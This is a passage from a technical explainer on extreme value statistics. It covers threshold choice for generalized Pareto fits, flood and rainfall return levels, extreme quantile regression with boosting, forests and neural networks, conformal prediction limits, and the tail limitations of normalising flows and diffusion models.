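The first step is to group exceedances that belong to the same event. If the river typically stays above 500 for four days, three floods a year produce twelve daily exceedances. Using λ = 12 in the formula would raise the 100-year level from 1,070 to 1,209 at a shape of zero, and would treat the 360 exceedances from 90 floods as independent observations. Analysts usually keep only the peak of each cluster, but they can instead estimate the *extremal index*, which is one divided by the average cluster size, here a quarter.

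Choosing the threshold is harder. A low threshold lets in ordinary values that do not follow the GPD, which biases the fit, while a high one leaves few exceedances and a noisy estimate. The scale formula above provides a check: above a suitable threshold, the estimated shape should stay roughly constant as the threshold rises, and the average excess should follow a straight line. In practice, plots of both are noisy. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 selection procedures and found none entirely satisfactory, partly because most distributions change gradually from bulk to tail and so have no correct threshold. In their simulations, the threshold that gave the best estimate of the 0.999 quantile usually lay between the 0.87 and 0.9 quantiles, though it could be identified only by knowing the true value. Accepting some bias to reduce noise evidently improved the estimates.

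Published thresholds vary widely. In *Threshold detection for the generalized Pareto distribution*, Langousis, Mamalakis and colleagues (2016) estimated thresholds of 2 to 12 millimetres a day for 1,714 century-long rainfall records, whereas the Poisson rainfall study used the 97th to 99th percentiles of daily amounts.

After fixing the threshold, analysts usually estimate σ and ξ by maximum likelihood, which amounts to training with the log score on the exceedances alone. The standard error of the estimated shape ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n for n exceedances. With 90 exceedances and a true shape of zero, it is 0.105, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2, the full range of shapes in the table. Halving the standard error would take 120 years of data.

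The 100-year level is somewhat less uncertain than the table implies, because samples that overestimate the shape tend to underestimate the scale. Its standard error is about 127, which gives a symmetric 95% interval of roughly 820 to 1,320. But the data rule out very low levels much more firmly than very high ones, so a *profile-likelihood interval* usually extends further above the estimate than below it. To construct this interval, the analyst finds the best-fitting parameters that produce each candidate 100-year level, and keeps the level if the log-likelihood is no more than 1.92 below its overall maximum.

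The *Hill estimator* is a simpler alternative for heavy tails. It estimates the shape as H, the average of ln(Y/u) over the exceedances, which gives a return level of u(λT)^H. The standard error of H is only about ξ/√n, but the method assumes an exact power law starting at the threshold. If the flood excesses are really exponential with scale 100, H will converge to 0.17 as the record grows, and the 100-year level will come out at about 1,320 instead of 1,070. The estimate also changes when a constant is added to all the data, which is awkward for river heights because their zero point is arbitrary.

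Belzile and Davison applied both kinds of method to summer rainfall in Padova, Italy, from 1878 to 2016. The maximum-likelihood methods gave thresholds from 13.6 millimetres, which left 663 exceedances, to 53.1 millimetres, which left 34. Their estimated shapes ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but their estimated 100-year levels ranged only from 108 to 125 millimetres. The methods based mostly on the Hill estimator gave 100-year levels from 48 to 348 millimetres. The 48-millimetre estimate is clearly too low, because more than 40 daily totals in the record exceed it.

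Pooling sites is another way to reduce the uncertainty. Hydrologists can divide each river's floods by that river's typical flood and estimate one shape for a whole region. Official flood-frequency methods also use data from neighbouring gauges. If ten rivers share a shape and flood independently, pooling 90 exceedances from each would reduce the standard error of the shape from 0.105 to 0.033. Neighbouring rivers often flood in the same storm, so the real gain is smaller.

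### Joining the tail to the bulk

A GPD describes only what happens above the threshold, whereas a predictive distribution must cover every value. The most direct solution is to splice two models together. If H is a model of the bulk and φ is the probability of exceeding u, the spliced distribution function is

F(y) = (1 − φ)H(y)/H(u) for y ≤ u, and 1 − φ(1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ) for y > u.

Suppose the grid operator trusts the normal curve for tomorrow's peak demand (mean 45 GW, standard deviation 2 GW) only up to 48 GW. Demand has a 6.7% chance of exceeding that level, and past excesses above it suggest an exponential tail with scale 1.3 GW. The chance of exceeding the 50 GW capacity is then 0.067 × exp(−2/1.3), or 1.4%, compared with 0.62% under the normal curve. The forecast below 48 GW is unchanged.

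The density of this splice jumps from 0.065 to 0.051 per gigawatt at 48 GW. Forcing the two densities to meet removes the jump, but the tail parameters then depend on the bulk model, and a poor fit in one part can spoil the other. A *dynamic mixture* avoids a sharp join by gradually shifting weight from a bulk density to a GPD density. It tends to perform poorly in practice, according to Belzile and Davison, and nothing guarantees that the GPD will dominate in the upper tail. When they fitted one to the Padova data, the GPD supplied half the weight from the smallest rainfall totals onwards, so light rain may have influenced its shape.

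The *extended GPD* does without a threshold. Papastathopoulos and Tawn (2011), in *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation*, added a parameter to the GPD so that it would fit from a lower threshold without changing the far tail. Philippe Naveau and colleagues (2016) developed the idea into a model for all positive rainfall amounts. Its simplest version raises the GPD's distribution function to a power κ:

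F(y) = (1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ))^κ.

If S is the GPD's probability of exceeding y, the new exceedance probability is 1 − (1 − S)^κ, which is close to κS when S is small. With κ = 2, a probability of 0.001 becomes about 0.002, and the shape of the far tail stays the same. Near zero, F is roughly proportional to y^κ, so κ controls how common light rain is. Setting κ = 1 recovers the GPD. *A comparison of methods for modeling marginal non-zero daily rainfall* (2018), a study of 16,968 Australian sites, reports that Naveau's group tried four versions and that this one performed best overall. *Spatio-temporal modeling of urban extreme rainfall events at high resolution* (2026) adds a separate probability of exactly zero rain to account for dry periods.

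The drawback is that one set of parameters has to fit both drizzle and cloudbursts. Most wet days are ordinary, so they dominate the likelihood, which is the problem that threshold methods avoid. Naveau and colleagues found that the model fits heavy rain better if it ignores the exact size of small amounts and uses only the fact that they were small. The estimates of κ and ξ are also strongly correlated, and Belzile and Davison doubt that the extra uncertainty is always worth accepting.

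A model of the whole distribution can also prevent contradictions between time scales, which may arise at long return periods even when separately fitted curves each match their own data well. Ailliot, Gaetan and Naveau (2026), in *A parsimonious tail compliant multiscale statistical model for aggregated rainfall*, cite an analysis of 81 Swiss stations in which the estimated shape parameter ξ fell from 0.3 for 30-minute rainfall to about zero for daily totals. If both estimates were right, the 30-minute return level would eventually exceed the daily one, which is impossible because a day's total includes the rain from every half-hour in it. Their model keeps ξ the same at every time scale and allows the bulk of the distribution to vary. It has eight parameters per station and covers periods from six minutes to three days.

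### Where the assumptions fail

The theorems describe a limit, and the thresholds used in practice can be far from it. The normal distribution has a limiting shape of zero, but when Belzile and Davison fitted a GPD to ten million simulated normal values above the 0.9 quantile, they estimated a shape of −0.123. Above the 0.99 quantile, the estimate was still −0.088. The first fit implies a maximum about five or six standard deviations above the mean, although the normal distribution has no maximum. That fit still matched the true quantiles closely except in about the highest 1 in 10,000 exceedances.

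The error is in the other direction for the lognormal distribution. Its limiting shape is also zero, but a GPD fitted above the 0.8 quantile has an estimated shape of 0.28. That fit overestimates the 0.999 quantile by only 3%, whereas fixing the shape at zero underestimates it by half. The fitted curve is about 30% too high for the level that one value in 100,000 exceeds, and gives nearly double the true value for the level that one in ten million exceeds. A GPD can therefore be a good approximation at moderate distances beyond the data even when its estimated shape is wrong, but a good fit to the exceedances is weak evidence about levels thousands of times rarer.

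Extremes with several causes are more dangerous, because the record may contain no events from the cause that matters most. Suppose snowmelt produces 2.9 floods a year above 500, with exponential excesses of scale 80, and hurricanes produce one such flood a decade, with scale 300. The true 100-year level is about 1,200, and nearly all the risk at that level comes from hurricanes. A 20-year record has a one in seven chance of containing no hurricane flood. An analyst who fitted the snowmelt floods correctly would then estimate a 100-year level of about 950, which the river exceeds once in 31 years on average. Fitting each cause separately and adding the yearly rates solves the problem if there are enough events of each kind, or if hurricane data from elsewhere can make up for having too few.

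Varying conditions can also change the type of tail. Allen and colleagues describe an outcome that is exponential on each occasion, with a rate that varies between occasions according to a gamma distribution. Over the long run, the outcomes follow a GPD with a positive shape parameter, which has a heavy tail. A heavy tail in the historical record therefore doesn't imply that tomorrow's predictive distribution has one, and a forecast for tomorrow needs tail parameters that depend on predictors.

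A changing climate breaks the assumption that all observations come from the same distribution. If warming raised the scale in the flood example from 100 to 110, with a shape of zero, the old 100-year flow of 1,070 would recur about every 60 years. Such a change is hard to detect from a single record. In Padova, the 0.9 quantile of summer rainfall on wet days was about 3.4 millimetres higher from 1950 onwards than before. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the variation within the season, and Belzile and Davison treated the series as stationary for simplicity. Analysts can instead let the threshold or the parameters vary with time, but they must assume that the trend will continue.

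### The fat-tail objection

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that single-number forecasts make no sense for quantities with very heavy tails, such as deaths in pandemics. They describe tails by the exponent α, which equals 1/ξ. Forecasting an average relies on the law of large numbers, under which the sample mean approaches the true mean. If α is 1 or less, the true mean is infinite, so the sample mean has no finite value to approach. If α is between 1 and 2, the true mean is finite, but the sample mean may need an impractical number of observations to get near it. For α of about 1.13, they calculate that it would take 10¹⁴ observations to match the reliability of 30 observations from a normal distribution. As a rule of thumb, they treat any quantity with α of 2.5 or less (ξ of 0.4 or more) as impossible to forecast in practice.

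They recommend extreme value theory and cite its use in designing Dutch dykes. Return levels are quantiles, which exist even when the mean does not. With a shape of 1, the average flood in the example would be infinite, but the 100-year level would be 30,400. River flows and rainfall also tend to have shapes well below 0.4. Losses can have heavier tails. If damage grows with the cube of the flow, a shape of 0.2 for the flow becomes 0.6 for the damage, at least until there is nothing left to damage. A river might therefore have a usable 100-year level even though its average annual damage is very hard to estimate.

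The paper was part of a dispute with Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020). Their *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* calls the attack on point forecasts a straw man, because serious modellers of skewed quantities already use full predictive distributions. That is a fair answer about good practice, but those distributions may still have inaccurate tails.

Ioannidis and colleagues also object to the evidence that pandemics have α below 1. It comes from 72 major epidemics, which they consider a badly biased sample because people remember the worst outbreaks. Taleb and colleagues reply that extreme value theory is meant to study extremes, that the data cover only events with more than 1,000 deaths, and that the estimate stays below 1 when they resample the data or leave events out. Selecting events above a threshold is legitimate, but Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that thousands of outbreaks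 may have passed 1,000 deaths, most of them unrecorded. Resampling the recorded events cannot correct for that. If the missing outbreaks were mostly the smaller ones, the tail would look heavier than it is. A threshold high enough for the record to be nearly complete would reduce the bias but leave fewer events to estimate from.

The two sides also disagree about decisions. Ioannidis and colleagues ask whether society should prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance or a 0.001% chance, and at what cost. That question can be answered with the cost-loss model when both the cost and the loss are known and finite. Taleb and colleagues reject that kind of calculation for threats to survival.

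The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed both papers in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020) and concluded that point forecasts are "close to useless" and distributional forecasts "really hard". Tail estimates can be very uncertain even with complete records and the right family of curves. If 72 independent events followed a GPD with a true shape of 1, the 95% interval for the level that one event in a hundred exceeds would run from less than a quarter of the estimate to more than four times it.

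## How can the tail change with today's conditions?

Statisticians forecast tomorrow's tail by letting its parameters depend on predictors such as temperature, recent rain or yesterday's market losses. This is difficult because the few extreme outcomes in the data are barely enough to estimate a single tail, let alone how it changes with the predictors.

### Light tails that add up to a heavy one

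Recall the example from Allen and colleagues, in which an outcome Y is exponential with a rate Δ that varies from day to day. If Δ follows a gamma distribution with shape 1/γ and rate 1/γ, its average is 1, and averaging the daily exceedance probabilities gives

P(Y > t) = E[e^(−Δt)] = (1 + γt)^(−1/γ).

This is a GPD with shape γ, although every daily tail has a shape of zero.

When γ = 0.25, Y exceeds 10 on 0.67% of days over the long run. The chance is 0.0045% on a day with a rate of 1 and 0.67% on a day with a rate of 0.5. Most exceedances come from days with even lower rates, and the average rate on days when Y exceeds 10 is 0.29.

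On a day with a rate of 1, a forecaster who used the long-run curve would overstate the chance of exceeding 10 by a factor of nearly 150. A levee designer could make the opposite mistake by assuming that the long-run tail is light because each day's tail is light.

The right shape also depends on what the forecaster knows. If the forecaster can't observe today's rate but has seen four earlier outcomes produced by the same rate, Bayes' rule gives a GPD for the next outcome with a shape of 0.125, halfway between the long-run value and zero. Good predictors have a similar effect in this example, because they explain variation that would otherwise make the tail heavier. Estimating the shape after accounting for the predictors is therefore safer than copying it from a long-run analysis. The estimated shape need not be zero. Daily financial returns, for example, usually keep a heavy tail even after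 allowing for changes in volatility.

### Quantile regression and its limits

The most direct approach is *quantile regression*, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978. It finds the function q(x) of the predictors x that minimises the average pinball loss at a given level. In the simplest version, q is a straight line, and the modeller fits a separate line for each level.

Quantile lines fitted separately can cross. Suppose the fitted 0.95 quantile of electricity demand is 60 GW at 10°C and rises by 0.8 GW for each degree below that, while the 0.99 quantile is 63 GW at 10°C and rises by 0.5 GW per degree. The lines meet at 0°C, and at −5°C the 0.95 quantile is 72 GW while the 0.99 quantile is 70.5 GW, which is impossible for a distribution. Crossing is most likely at high quantile levels, where the estimated slopes are noisy, and at unusual predictor values, which are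 often the ones that matter. Modellers can forbid crossing during fitting or sort the quantiles afterwards, but neither remedy adds information about the tail.

Victor Chernozhukov's 2005 theory of extremal quantile regression considers quantile levels τ that approach 1 as the number of observations n grows. It calls the level *intermediate* if the expected number of exceedances, n(1 − τ), grows without limit, and *extreme* if that number settles at a finite value, possibly zero. In practice, the expected number is a good guide to whether ordinary quantile regression can handle a level. Ten winters of 150 evenings give 75 expected exceedances at level 0.95, which is enough, and 1.5 at level 0.999, which is too few.

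### Extrapolating from a moderate quantile

The usual solution has two steps. The modeller first estimates an intermediate quantile Q_x(τ₀) from the predictors by quantile regression, and uses it as a threshold that moves with conditions. The second step fits a GPD to the excesses over that threshold, with a scale σ(x) and shape ξ(x) that may also depend on the predictors. For any higher level τ, the estimated quantile is

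Q_x(τ) = Q_x(τ₀) + (σ(x)/ξ(x)) × [((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^ξ(x) − 1].

In another example, a power system larger than the earlier one has a shape of −0.1 every day. Exceedances of the 0.999 quantile are 50 times rarer than exceedances of the 0.95 quantile. Since 50^(−0.1) is 0.676, the formula adds 3.24 times the scale to the 0.95 quantile.

| | Mild day | Cold day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 quantile | 60 GW | 68 GW |
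| Scale | 2 GW | 3 GW |
| 0.999 quantile | 66.5 GW | 77.7 GW |
| Probability of exceeding 72 GW | 0.0005% | 1.2% |

The 0.999 quantiles differ by 11.2 GW, of which 8 GW comes from the moving threshold and the rest from the change in scale. If the modeller had moved the threshold but kept the scale at 2 GW, the cold day's 0.999 quantile would have been 74.5 GW, which has a true exceedance probability of 0.44%, more than four times the intended 0.1%. Quantiles above the threshold can't cross, because the formula increases with τ at every x.

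The threshold for each training day should come from a model fitted without that day. Otherwise a flexible model can move the threshold towards the highest outcomes and make the excesses look too small. The pinball loss at level 0.999 is almost useless for choosing between versions of the tail model, so most of the methods below use the GPD's log score on held-out excesses. That score can't be used to choose τ₀, because each τ₀ gives a different set of excesses.

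When the tail is heavy, the modeller can instead use the power law behind the Hill estimator and multiply the intermediate quantile by ((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^ξ(x). *High-Dimensional Extreme Quantile Regression* (2024) combines this formula with a penalised regression for data sets with many predictors. With a fixed number of predictors, the relative error is of order log(k/(n(1 − τ)))/√k, where k is the number of exceedances used. For 75 exceedances in 1,500 observations, this expression is about 60% larger at the 0.9999 quantile than at the 0.999 quantile. The power law would not suit the demand example, where the shape parameter is negative.

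### Learning how the parameters vary

The least flexible method comes from finance. Alexander McNeil and Rüdiger Frey (2000) wrote each day's loss as μ + σz, where μ and the volatility σ change from day to day and z is a random shock whose distribution stays the same. They estimated volatility with a GARCH model, in which tomorrow's variance depends on today's variance and the size of today's shock. They divided out the volatility and fitted a single GPD to the largest shocks. If the 0.999 quantile of z is 4.5 and μ is zero, the 0.999 quantile of the loss is 4.5% when volatility is 1% and 13.5% when it is 3%. Every large shock helps estimate the same tail, which makes good use of scarce data, but the method assumes that conditions change only the location and scale of the distribution.

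In additive models, the GPD parameters can be sums of smooth curves, one for each predictor. An analyst can plot each curve and see, for example, how the scale grows as temperature falls. But a sum leaves out interactions, such as heavy rain being more dangerous when the river is already high, unless the analyst adds them by hand. The models also perform worse when many of the predictors are irrelevant.

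Gradient boosting handles both problems better. Velthoen, Dombry and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression*, start with the same GPD for every day and improve it with hundreds of small decision trees. At each step they calculate how a small change in the scale or shape would alter the log score of each excess. They fit one tree to these derivatives for the scale and another for the shape, then add a shrunken copy of both trees to the model. A single very large excess can produce a very large step, so they cap the step size. Tree depth controls the model's complexity. Trees of depth zero keep a parameter constant, trees of depth one give an additive model, and deeper trees allow interactions between predictors.

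They tested the method on simulated data, where the true quantiles were known. The first design had 2,000 observations and 40 predictors, only one of which affected the heavy-tailed outcome, doubling its scale when positive. A threshold at level 0.8 left only about 400 excesses. The second design had 5,000 observations and 10 predictors, two of which affected the tail, and the scale depended on an interaction between them. Over 1,000 repetitions of each design, boosting had lower average errors than a constant GPD and two kinds of quantile forest. At level 0.9995, where the first design has one expected exceedance, a few very large errors raised the forests' average error above three quarters of their individual errors. Boosting with 40 predictors was about as accurate as an additive model with four. Trees of depth one did poorly in the second design because they could not represent the interaction.

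Velthoen and colleagues also modelled daily rainfall at seven Dutch weather stations, using 3,256 days of observations and summaries of a 51-member weather ensemble. Day of the year was the most important predictor of the tail's shape at six stations, with heavier tails in summer and autumn. On the wettest day at each of three stations, when 50 to 67 millimetres fell, the predicted 0.9995 quantile was close to the 75 millimetres that trigger a code orange warning. This is encouraging, but these days were chosen because heavy rain fell, so they give little evidence of how often the forecast would have raised false alarms.

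A random forest can instead identify past days that resemble today. In *Extremal Random Forests*, Gnecco, Terefe and Engelke (2022) use many trees to divide the training days into groups. If today falls into a group of 20 training days in one tree, that tree gives each of those days a weight of 1/20, and the final weights are averages over all trees. The method then fits a GPD to the excesses, weighted accordingly. The trees must group days by the whole distribution of the outcome. In the 40-predictor design the mean is the same everywhere, so a standard forest, which looks for differences in the mean, would miss the change in scale. Gnecco and colleagues therefore grow the trees with quantile losses at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

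Under certain assumptions, the forest's estimates of the scale and shape provably converge to the true values as the data grow. No such result exists for the boosting method, because the GPD's log score is not convex and standard proofs do not apply. In simulations the forest was competitive with boosting and needed less tuning. It also includes a penalty that reduces how much the estimated shape varies with the predictors. Many analysts go further and keep the shape constant, since it is hard to estimate even without predictors.

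### A neural network on the Aare

Neural networks can also use the order of events, such as several wet days followed by a storm. Pasche and Engelke train a network to estimate the GPD parameters σ and ξ. Estimates of the two tend to be strongly correlated, which makes training unstable, so the network predicts ξ and σ(1 + ξ) instead. It also receives the estimated intermediate quantile, which contains information from ordinary days that the excesses lack. Adding this quantile as an input improved the competing methods too.

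In a simulated time series of 7,000 steps, the network had the lowest error at high levels, ahead of boosting, an additive model and a linear autoregressive method. A version with a moving threshold but a constant GPD did poorly. The best threshold was at level 0.8, lower than analysts normally choose for a single tail. A lower threshold leaves more excesses, which a flexible model needs to learn how the tail varies.

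The network also performed best in three simulated designs without time dependence, one of which came from the boosting study. But in these tests all the extreme-value methods used the true intermediate quantile rather than an estimate, so the results apply only to the second step.

Pasche and Engelke then forecast the flow of the Aare river in Bern one day ahead, using the previous ten days of flow at two gauges and rainfall at six stations. They trained and tuned the model on data from 1930 to 1958 and tested it on data from 1958 to 2014, without refitting. On 21 August 2005, the day before the river first exceeded its estimated 100-year level in a record flood, the forecast probability of that exceedance was about 2.5%, or 920 times its long-run value of about one in 36,500 per day.

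They also considered a warning rule with a threshold of 100 times the long-run probability, or about 0.27%. It would have given advance warning of all four episodes in the test period when the river exceeded the 100-year level. It would also have issued 1.3 warnings a year, or about 74 over nearly 57 years, which is one such flood for every 18 warnings. That would be excellent for a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, but not for one with a ratio of 0.2. Four floods are too few to estimate the hit rate precisely.

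The fixed 100-year level should have been exceeded about 0.6 times in that period. Large floods became more frequent in the 1990s for reasons that remain unclear. A model that uses current rain and flow can adapt to such a change if those predictors reflect it. Even so, outcomes exceeded the network's predicted quantiles slightly too often.

Random errors in the quantiles may explain part of that excess. Suppose the tail is exponential and a forecaster's 0.999 quantile is one scale unit too high on half the days and one unit too low on the other half. The errors average zero, but exceedances occur 1.5 times per thousand days instead of once, because the low estimates add more exceedances than the high estimates remove.

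### How much do the comparisons show?

Sebastian Engelke co-wrote the boosting, forest and network papers, and each reports that its own method was at least competitive with the alternatives tested. All three report that methods without tail extrapolation fail at extreme levels, and that a flexible tail helps when the true relationship is complicated. The ranking among the flexible methods is less certain because it depends on the simulation design and on how carefully the researchers tuned the competing methods.

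More recent work has not settled the question. El Bernoussi and El Arrouchi (2025), in *A simulation study comparing statistical approaches for estimating extreme quantile regression*, found that the network predicted quantiles more accurately than a regression model for block maxima, but they compared only those two methods, on time-series data that suit a recurrent network. *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* (2025) combines forest weights with the GEV distribution and reports better results than two quantile forests, neither of which can extrapolate. *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (2026) and *Existence and consistency of weighted maximum likelihood estimator for extreme quantile regression* (2026) develop the GEV approach further, and the second addresses its estimator's theoretical properties. With a few hundred excesses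 and a handful of predictors, an additive model or a constant shape is probably a sensible starting point, and a more flexible method should be used only if it performs better on held-out data.

### Conditions outside the training data

Extreme value theory supports extrapolation to higher outcomes under given conditions, but it gives no rule for how the threshold or scale should change when tomorrow is colder than any day in the training data. On such a day, a linear model continues its trend, a tree repeats its prediction for the coldest training days, and a neural network can predict almost anything.

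Extrapolating beyond the observed range of the predictors requires another assumption. Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen's *Engression* (2023) assumes that noise is added to the predictors before the function f is applied, so Y = f(X + ε). If demand depends on an effective temperature that differs from the measured one by up to 3 degrees, outcomes on a day of −5°C contain information about f down to −8°C. In most regression models, Y = f(X) + ε, and the same outcomes contain information about f only at −5°C.

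For a single predictor, Shen and Meinshausen prove that the model can recover conditional quantiles beyond the training range, by a distance that depends on the quantile. At −7°C, the median depends only on f(−7), which can be estimated from the data, but the 0.999 quantile depends on f at nearly −10°C, which can't. When the noise has a limited range, engression therefore extends the median much further than the dangerous tail. The extrapolation also requires the model's assumption about the noise to hold. If the noise actually comes from factories switching on and off, the spread of demand on cold days can't be used to infer demand on colder ones.

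*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) reviews two alternatives. One assumes that the derivatives of the regression function outside the range of the data stay within the bounds seen inside it, which gives upper and lower limits instead of a single prediction. The other, called progression, rescales the predictor and outcome to a standard distribution, after which their relationship at large values is often close to linear. Its relative error can be controlled up to a limit that depends on the sample size. Both methods predict the centre of the distribution, so forecasting the tail would still require a model for the spread around it.

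### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

*Conformal prediction* uses separate calibration data to correct any model's forecasts. To set an upper limit on demand, the forecaster subtracts the predicted quantile from the outcome on each of n calibration days and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. To cover a share 1 − α of future outcomes, the forecaster then adds the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, to each new predicted quantile. If the new day is *exchangeable* with the calibration days, meaning that every ordering of the days is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any rank. The coverage is then at least 1 − α, however bad the original model is.

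The guarantee becomes useless for extremes. If α is below 1/(n + 1), the required rank is n + 1, but there are only n calibration days, so the upper limit is infinite. A finite 0.999 limit needs at least 999 calibration days, and a finite 0.9999 limit needs 9,999, or about 27 years.

In *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) fit a GPD to the largest calibration scores, extrapolate to a high quantile, and use the upper end of its confidence interval in place of the missing score. For a 0.999 limit, they can take a 99.95% confidence interval for the 0.9995 quantile. An outcome can exceed the limit only if the interval misses the true quantile or the outcome exceeds that quantile, and each has a probability of about 0.0005. The coverage is therefore at least 0.999 if the confidence interval is accurate. The interval's accuracy depends on the GPD approximation, so the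 method loses the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction.

In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration points and values of α down to 0.00001, the recommended version reached its target coverage in nearly every setting, even when the original model was poor. Using the GPD's best estimate instead of the upper end of the interval often gave too little coverage. However, the recommended version's limits are often higher than necessary, especially for lighter tails. With 1,000 points and the smallest α, the calculation also had numerical problems in up to 85% of repetitions.

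For the river Aare, Pasche and colleagues calibrated several models on ten years of data and tested them on 38. Their method met the target at every level for every model, while ordinary conformal limits were infinite at the two highest levels. At the highest level, 0.9999, the expected number of exceedances was only 1.4, so a method that failed twice as often as intended would still have had a 23% chance of producing at most one exceedance. They also excluded the years after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed, so the test did not include the 2005 flood. They weighted the calibration data by season, which helps with regular changes but not with a new regime.

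Both kinds of conformal guarantee hold only on average over all days. A 0.999 limit could fail on 1% of the coldest tenth of evenings and never on the others, and its overall coverage would still be correct. On those cold evenings, when the operator faces nearly all the risk, the limit would fail ten times as often as stated. No method can guarantee coverage under each set of conditions without further assumptions, so the accuracy of tonight's limit still depends on how well the underlying model has learned the effect of the cold.

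## What limits the tails that neural networks can produce?

The form of a network's output restricts which tails it can produce, so a network with plenty of data and a suitable training loss can still produce the wrong tail. A network that outputs a normal distribution always has a normal tail, however much weight the loss gives to extremes. Networks that generate random samples or output a few quantiles also have limits, but less obvious ones.

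### Outputs with a built-in tail

Many forecasting networks output the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. In every such forecast, the 0.999 quantile is 1.88 times as far above the mean as the 0.95 quantile, so the network can lengthen the tail only by widening the rest of the distribution. For a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose shape parameter is 0.25, this ratio is 3.36.

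Outputs that are flexible in the bulk of the distribution can be even more restrictive in the tail. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Chronos-T5, an Amazon forecasting model, chooses among 4,096 bins. The model therefore can't predict a value above the highest bin. Some recurrent networks for river forecasting also have an upper limit on their predictions, because their internal signals saturate.

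One remedy is to keep the bins for the bulk and attach a GPD at each end, as in *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021). The loss for learning the bins depends on the probability the network gave to the correct bin, not on how far the outcome was from the forecast mean, so a single huge outlier has little effect on training. The thresholds are quantiles of the binned forecast, so they change with conditions. The network that Pasche and Engelke applied to the Aare river also has a GPD output.

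*DeepLévy* (2026) uses a mixture of stable distributions instead and reports much better estimates of tail risk for financial and epidemic data. But a stable distribution is either normal or has a shape parameter above 0.5, which implies infinite variance. So it can't have a shape of 0.2, which would be more typical of rainfall.

### Why bounded steepness matters

A *normalising flow* generates samples by drawing random noise Z, usually from a normal distribution, and passing it through an invertible network T. T is *Lipschitz* if, for some constant L, |T(a) − T(b)| ≤ L|a − b| for all a and b, which means its steepness never exceeds L. Networks made of linear layers and standard activation functions have this property, which also helps keep training stable.

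Setting b = 0 gives |T(Z)| ≤ |T(0)| + L|Z|. The output can therefore exceed a high level x only if the noise is large enough:

P(T(Z) > x) ≤ P(|Z| > (x − |T(0)|)/L).

For normal noise, the right-hand side falls roughly like exp(−x²/(2L²)), which is faster than any power law or exponential tail. If L is 10 and T(0) is zero, the chance that the output exceeds 30 is at most 0.27%, and the chance that it exceeds 60 is at most two in a billion. Under a power law with a shape parameter of 0.5, doubling the level would only divide the probability by four.

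Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, proved a more general version of this result that also covers several dimensions and other light-tailed noise. To turn normal noise into a Pareto distribution with a shape of 0.5, T would have to map 3 to 27, 4 to 178 and 5 to 1,868, and its slope would keep growing. Jaini and colleagues also tested Real-NVP, a popular flow, on a target with an estimated tail coefficient (equivalent to the shape parameter) of 0.81. The flow's output had a coefficient of 0.15, the same as the noise.

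The theorem applies only in the limit, so a flow with a large enough L could follow a power law up to any chosen quantile. But it would have to learn the steepest part of T from very little data, since 10,000 draws of normal noise contain on average only 0.3 values above 4.

### Heavier noise or lighter data

Jaini and colleagues use noise with a heavier tail and learn its heaviness during training. Hickling and Prangle (2024) instead use a transformation that isn't Lipschitz in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*.

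Another option is to transform the data so that its tails are lighter. In *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, Pachebat (2026) replaces each heavy-tailed value x with sign(x) × log(1 + |x|), trains a model on the result, and reverses the transformation on the generated samples. The model uses *flow matching*, in which a network learns velocities that gradually carry noise to data. Taking logarithms turns a power law into an exponential tail, which is much easier to approximate. By the bound above, a Lipschitz flow still can't match an exponential tail exactly, so reversing the transformation gives a far tail no heavier than that of a lognormal distribution. In practice, the approximation may hold far enough out to be useful.

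Pachebat compared the log method with flows that use heavy-tailed noise or a tail-modifying layer, on simulated data with up to 100 dimensions and 10,000 training samples. In 100 dimensions, the median relative error in the average of the worst 1% of outcomes was 27% for the log method and 68% to 82% for the earlier methods. With the heaviest tail tested, a shape of 0.67, 2% of the log method's runs failed badly, compared with 46% to 59% for the earlier methods. The advantage was smaller for lighter tails: with a shape of 0.4 and ten dimensions, a standard measure of distance from the true distribution was 0.080 for the log method and 0.083 for the closest earlier method. Most river and weather data have still lighter tails, so the benefit for them is probably smaller than in this benchmark.

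### Do heavy tails help diffusion models?

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from corrupted data, then generates samples by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. Pandey, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models*, replaced the usual normal noise with Student t noise, whose tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom, ν, decrease. They tested the change on US weather data by predicting vertical wind speed and the liquid water in a column of air, both an hour ahead. The tail mismatch in the table is the largest gap in the tails between the distribution functions of the forecasts and the data.

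| Variable | Noise | CRPS | Tail mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid water | Normal | 1.696 | 0.715 |
| Liquid water | Student t, ν = 5 | 1.609 | 0.665 |
| Liquid water | Student t, ν = 3 | 1.649 | 0.419 |
| Vertical wind | Normal | 0.304 | 0.345 |
| Vertical wind | Student t, ν = 5 | 0.301 | 0.323 |
| Vertical wind | Student t, ν = 3 | 0.295 | 0.111 |

Heavier noise improved both measures, but for liquid water the version with the best CRPS had a much worse tail than the version with ν = 3. Setting ν = 3 also raised the root-mean-square error for wind from 0.664 to 0.734. For liquid water, even the best ensemble had only about 30% of the spread needed to match its errors.

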